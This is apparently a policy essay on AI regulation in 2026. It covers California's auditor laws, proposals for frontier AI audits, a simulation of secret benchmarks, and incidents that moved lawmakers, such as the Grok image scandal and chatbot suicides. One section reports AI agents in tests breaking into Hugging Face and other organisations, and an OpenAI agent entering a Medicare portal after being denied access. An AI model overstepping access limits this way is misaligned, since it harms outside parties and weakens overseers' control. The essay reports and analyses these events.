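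Three weeks before the accord, Newsom signed two California laws about AI auditors. They revive only part of what SB 53 lost in 2025, because they regulate audits but do not require them. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. A second, optional tier gives state approval to organisations that demonstrate expertise in AI risks.

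A company sued over harm from its model can point to such an audit, which the court must treat as relevant but not conclusive. This gives companies a reason to pay for one, though lawyers do not yet know how much protection it will provide. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready. The state did make independent child-safety audits compulsory that month for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

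Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, said the industry could not "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also be too lenient, as the experiment in Gujarat showed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's safety claims using confidential information, including the internals of its models, its training records and interviews with staff. The audit would cover the whole company, not only the products it sells, because a model can do harm even when only employees use it. It would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

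The proposal defines four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system.
- At level 2 they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's word, and assess risks across the organisation.
- Levels 3 and 4 require methods that do not exist yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

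Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 audits for the leading companies. Under such an audit, a company could still withhold test results, as Boeing did when it kept a disastrous simulator test from the FAA. The accord does not specify which level its audits must meet.

An audit of a company that changes its models every few weeks also goes out of date quickly. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after an incident or a new release.

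To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose rules to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and company. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but do not choose one. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, a sanction that the food industry's private audits lacked. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more demand for audits, but they are also among the few people who know what such audits can currently find.

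### Tests that companies cannot study for

An auditor needs tests that measure what they are supposed to. Developers who know a test's questions can train for it, so evaluators often keep the questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when an evaluator does this and companies, customers, investors and a regulator respond.

The simulated market has six AI companies and 51 groups of customers. Each company's model has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Every month for 40 months, the companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. In some runs, language models make these decisions. A test score is a weighted average of the six abilities plus random error. Customers care about the same abilities but weight them differently from the test, so a company can raise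 its scores without satisfying its customers any better.

Dave and colleagues compared a market where all 13 tests were public with one where all were private. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 tests but moved them further apart on three, including tests of clinical and legal reasoning. The reason is that a private test rarely measures exactly the same mix of abilities as its public version. If cᵢ is a model's ability in area i, and pᵢ and hᵢ are the weights that the public and private versions give that area, switching to the private version changes the score by

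Σ cᵢ(hᵢ − pᵢ)

Suppose a model has an ability of 0.5 in medical knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning. It scores 0.605 on a public test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. On a private version that weights them at 55% and 45%, it scores 0.635, although it is no better at medicine. In the simulation, companies had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge because most tests rewarded reasoning, so the shift in weights inflated all their scores.

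The size of this effect depends on weights that the researchers chose, and they did not test whether real private tests drift in the same way. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. It still gives auditors a reason to check that a secret test measures the same thing as the public requirement it stands for. Dave and colleagues suggest using the simulation to study how well audits enforce voluntary safety promises, but they have not run that experiment, so the simulation offers no evidence on whether the accord's audits will work.

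### Should the industry write its own rules?

The argument for letting companies lead is mostly about speed and knowledge. Anthropic published its first framework more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and legislators could hardly have written one in 2023. Legal thresholds can also go out of date. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, follow the same practice in several countries, and pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits.

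The first objection is that the signatories would benefit. AI Central holds that they already have all four layers of control. If Congress later copies the accord into law, they will have written rules that they already meet and that smaller competitors must pay to satisfy. The meatpackers of 1906 and the toy companies of 2008 gained this way. But a rule that serves the companies that wrote it can still be good for the public, and legislators can protect small firms. SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from publishing a framework, so its main costs fall on the large companies that supported or opposed it.

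A more serious objection is that companies can revise their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but it is also a reason to doubt any safety promise a company makes alone. Maxwell and colleagues assumed that a voluntary step forestalls a law only if the company cannot reverse it, and companies can easily reverse these frameworks.

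A law like SB 53 makes companies disclose revisions to their frameworks, which slightly discourages revision. It may also unintentionally encourage vague frameworks, because a precise one gives the state attorney general more to enforce. Anthropic revised its framework less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the company gave other reasons, and the timing does not prove that the law caused the change. Promising less is the safest legal course for a company unless the law sets a minimum for what a framework must promise.

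## Artificial intelligence: how incidents and public opinion have moved companies and lawmakers

Legislators have several times acted on AI soon after a scandal, but the scandal may not have been the cause. The best evidence of a connection is a document, such as a bill whose text changed after the scandal. Participants' explanations are weaker evidence, because politicians and companies prefer reasons that flatter them, and timing alone is the weakest.

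### Sexualised images and the European ban

Apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude began to spread around 2017. Such images became an international scandal at the start of 2026, when users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok helped produce millions of sexual images of people who had not consented, including minors.

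That January, X limited Grok's image tool to paying users, then said it would stop the chatbot from putting real people in revealing clothing. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) attributes the new limits to the public backlash, but fear of penalties would explain their timing equally well. Indonesia and Malaysia had just blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation.

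In November 2025, before the scandal, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Members of the European Parliament, not the Commission, added the European ban to the package by amendment in March 2026, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on the package in May, and the ban applied from December 2.

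Whether Grok was the reason for the ban is open to interpretation. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the two, but Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects, gave Entrevue a different explanation. He thought the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through the platforms, so he targeted the technology instead. Both accounts can be true, since campaigners may have wanted a ban for years and the Grok incident may have won them the votes. They were also lucky that a bill companies wanted was already before the Parliament, because a separate law would probably have taken much longer.

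The EU's ban on "nudification" apps covers tools made for that purpose. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it also covers systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such use, so it can apply to a general chatbot too. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

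Public outcry led to the ban, but enforcement had hardly begun when it took effect. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

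### Chatbots and children

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and it announced new protections for minors within days. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the company promised parental controls. The main evidence that the lawsuits caused these changes is their close timing.

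Character.AI announced its largest change in October 2025, when it said users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations with its characters. It said it had considered news reports, questions from regulators, and the views of safety experts and parents. This list may be incomplete, because a company defending itself in court has to be careful about what it admits.

Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's law on companion chatbots, cited the death of Garcia's son in arguing for the bill, and Garcia campaigned with him. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and to issue a reminder every three hours to users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he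 thought it might amount to a total ban on minors using such products.

State attorneys general joined the families in suing OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, and that it encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

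Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Lawsuits, the loss of its youngest users and competition from much larger companies may all have contributed, but the sequence of events does not show which of them did. Forty-two attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

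### Agents that broke into outside systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents at 700. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during tests, and Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

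OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that it had begun an extensive review of its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. The review uncovered a breach that nobody in Australia had noticed. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, denied it access to some information, but the agent got in anyway. It saw health statistics and internal file names but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

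The delay in reporting the breach caused as much anger as the breach itself. OpenAI told the government 84 days after the breach happened. According to the dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the company took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to send a notice. A 15-day reporting deadline like the one in California's SB 53 might have halved the second period but would not have shortened the first.

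The government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox where the public can report security flaws, and staff at the agency that runs Medicare did not see the email until the next day. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that the prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

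Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review in direct response to the breach. The government also plans a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. Information Age writes that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for such a law, which suggests that the breach strengthened an existing plan.

OpenAI changed its practices too. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, by Fortune's count. In August it announced that it would pause some training for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Later that autumn it shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief said had fallen short in alignment tests. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, requires a written safety argument and a review before a model moves from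 research to use by staff, and again before release.

OpenAI says it took these measures in response to what its models did. Public pressure may have made the company stricter or quicker to publish, but the only evidence for that is the timing. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since few businesses will give an agent access to their systems if it may break into someone else's.

Members of Congress are more explicit about their reasons. When Representative Sara Jacobs introduced an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, she complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The sponsors of a bill on overseeing AI agents cited Hugging Face by name. But not every bill began with an incident. According to LawAI, Representative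 Lori Trahan wrote that she decided to support a frontier AI bill because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced that model in April, before any of these breaches were public.

Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House accord with the same companies.

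### SB 1047, election money and state laws

The industry had been more united against regulation in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire independent auditors every year. The attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

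Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The bills differed more in their requirements than in their coverage, so the strength of SB 1047's duties, and of the opposition to them, probably influenced the veto more than he acknowledged in the message. This is an inference from two documents, and no participant has confirmed it.

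Companies and investors then turned to elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safety rules.

AI companies also wanted federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. They argue, as boiler makers once did, that they cannot follow fifty sets of rules. But unlike the boiler code, the first AI proposals would have removed state rules without replacing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure after governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. That December, Trump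 ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for legislation to override them, but with an exemption for child-safety laws, which the families' campaign had made hard to attack.

In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, proposed a draft bill that would have created federal safety duties and, in exchange, blocked state laws about how companies build models for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the federal rules would have taken over from the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. People on both the left and the right objected. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption of state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

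Anthropic was meanwhile offering members of Congress its own draft bill. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the draft contained proposals it had been promoting since June. Anthropic's support for a law may be sincere, but it may also prefer one that would seldom apply to it.

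### What Americans think about AI and data centres

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though that figure includes "somewhat" concerned people who rarely think about the subject.

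People have done more about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed one in their own community. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes how conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups worked together over water, pollution and farmland. In New Mexico, for example, an environmental group challenged drilling permits for wells that would supply a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the November elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Truthout is a campaigning outlet, but its figures on local votes are specific enough to check.

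A moratorium on data centres does not directly change how a model behaves, but it may get the attention of companies that have ignored all other pressure, because they need the buildings. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the buildings represent voters' fears of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices. If he is right, some of the opposition to data centres could become support for AI regulation, but the part about water and electricity bills would not.

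### Did AI move votes in the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Several kinds of evidence, of varying quality, suggest that AI affected the result.

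The ballot measures are the clearest evidence of public opinion. Voters passed 40 of the 41 local measures to restrict data centres, often by wide margins. They voted directly on the restrictions, so there is little doubt about what they meant, although such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong.

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But voters can call many issues major when a pollster lists them, and Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Most people who were angry about those issues as well as data centres would presumably have voted the same way if data centres had not been an issue.

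Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy. By its count the day after the election, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were AI "boosters". This does not show that their position on AI hurt them. Newsweek's own scores put the average Republican on the booster side on data centres, so any election that went badly for Republicans would have removed a lot of boosters. To show an effect on their chances of re-election, researchers would have to compare boosters with other Republicans in similar districts.

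Politicians' actions before the vote are better evidence. In an internal memo on the Ohio Senate race, the Republicans' own campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to the Republican senator Jon Husted. It predicted that politicians elsewhere would avoid the subject if he lost, which he did. The committee had no reason to flatter the opponents of data centres, but it may have overrated an issue that Husted's opponent was advertising heavily.

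In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. When a campaign group found that some permits were still going out, the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott still lost the election to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. This is stronger evidence that public opinion changed politicians' positions than that it changed the outcome of the election.

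### Three bills in Congress

By early December Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI. Trahan had revised her bill, the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. He had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. The SAFE AI Act, by Jacobs, her fellow Democrat Don Beyer and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft. The table draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

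| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with its own evaluators inside companies |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | The government |
| Power over releases | Can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Must approve each advanced model before release | Sets binding standards and can block a model |
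| Liability to people harmed | Left to a separate bill by Trahan | None that Hashim and colleagues mention | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| State law | Overrides weaker laws, keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger laws | Keeps stronger laws |

Requiring government approval before release would build on an existing informal practice. The Center for American Progress describes how OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 at the government's request, then released it widely once the administration agreed. The MONITOR Act would put this practice into law, giving companies a procedure and letting the public see how officials decide.

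The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by letting the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and requiring human oversight of AI that does AI research. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, and companies release new models every few months.

The treatment of state law has changed most. The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan and Obernolte introduced it in July, would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a version that keeps stronger state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Only the timing suggests why she made the change, and voters' views on AI may have had little to do with it. Once Democrats had won the House, Trahan had less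 need to bargain with Republicans, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. With the seats they have won so far, Democrats would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter.

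### Should scandals drive legislation?

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and one bill from that summer supports his point. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous system. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. Although the breach made the bill newsworthy, the bill would probably not have covered it, because the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

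But legislators can correct such mistakes if they take a few months over a bill. The SAFE AI Act came four months later and would require the government to test models before a company uses them, even internally. Waiting for a calm moment also has a drawback, because without public attention the people who follow a bill most closely are usually those who would have to pay for it. California's legislature debated SB 1047 for months in 2024, with no major AI accident in the news, and the governor vetoed it.

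Scandals also help some victims more than others. Legislators acted for teenagers and for women in faked photographs, whose injuries are easy to understand. Someone who loses a job because hiring software misjudged them may never find out, and the same European package that banned undressing apps postponed the rules on such software. The Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, but the ban gave members of the Parliament something popular to point to when they voted for the postponement.

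Punishing companies for scandals may also teach them to keep quiet. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. A company that hadn't searched would not have had to apologise. Compulsory incident reporting reduces this problem because every company must disclose, but it cannot make a company search thoroughly. Aviation regulators addressed a similar problem by promising leniency to pilots who report their own mistakes. A comparable promise to AI companies would be harder to defend to the public, because a company that reports a mistake may also have profited from the haste that led to it.

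The most serious objection is that a very dangerous system might do irreparable harm the first time it fails, so a government that waits for a scandal may act too late. The events of 2026 are mildly encouraging. The Medicare breach exposed some statistics and file names, yet it led to a national taskforce and added to the case for a law. In the United States, intrusions that apparently hurt nobody led to several bills within months. Near misses can evidently prompt legislators to act when the public hears about them, but for now whether the public hears depends largely on what the companies choose to disclose.
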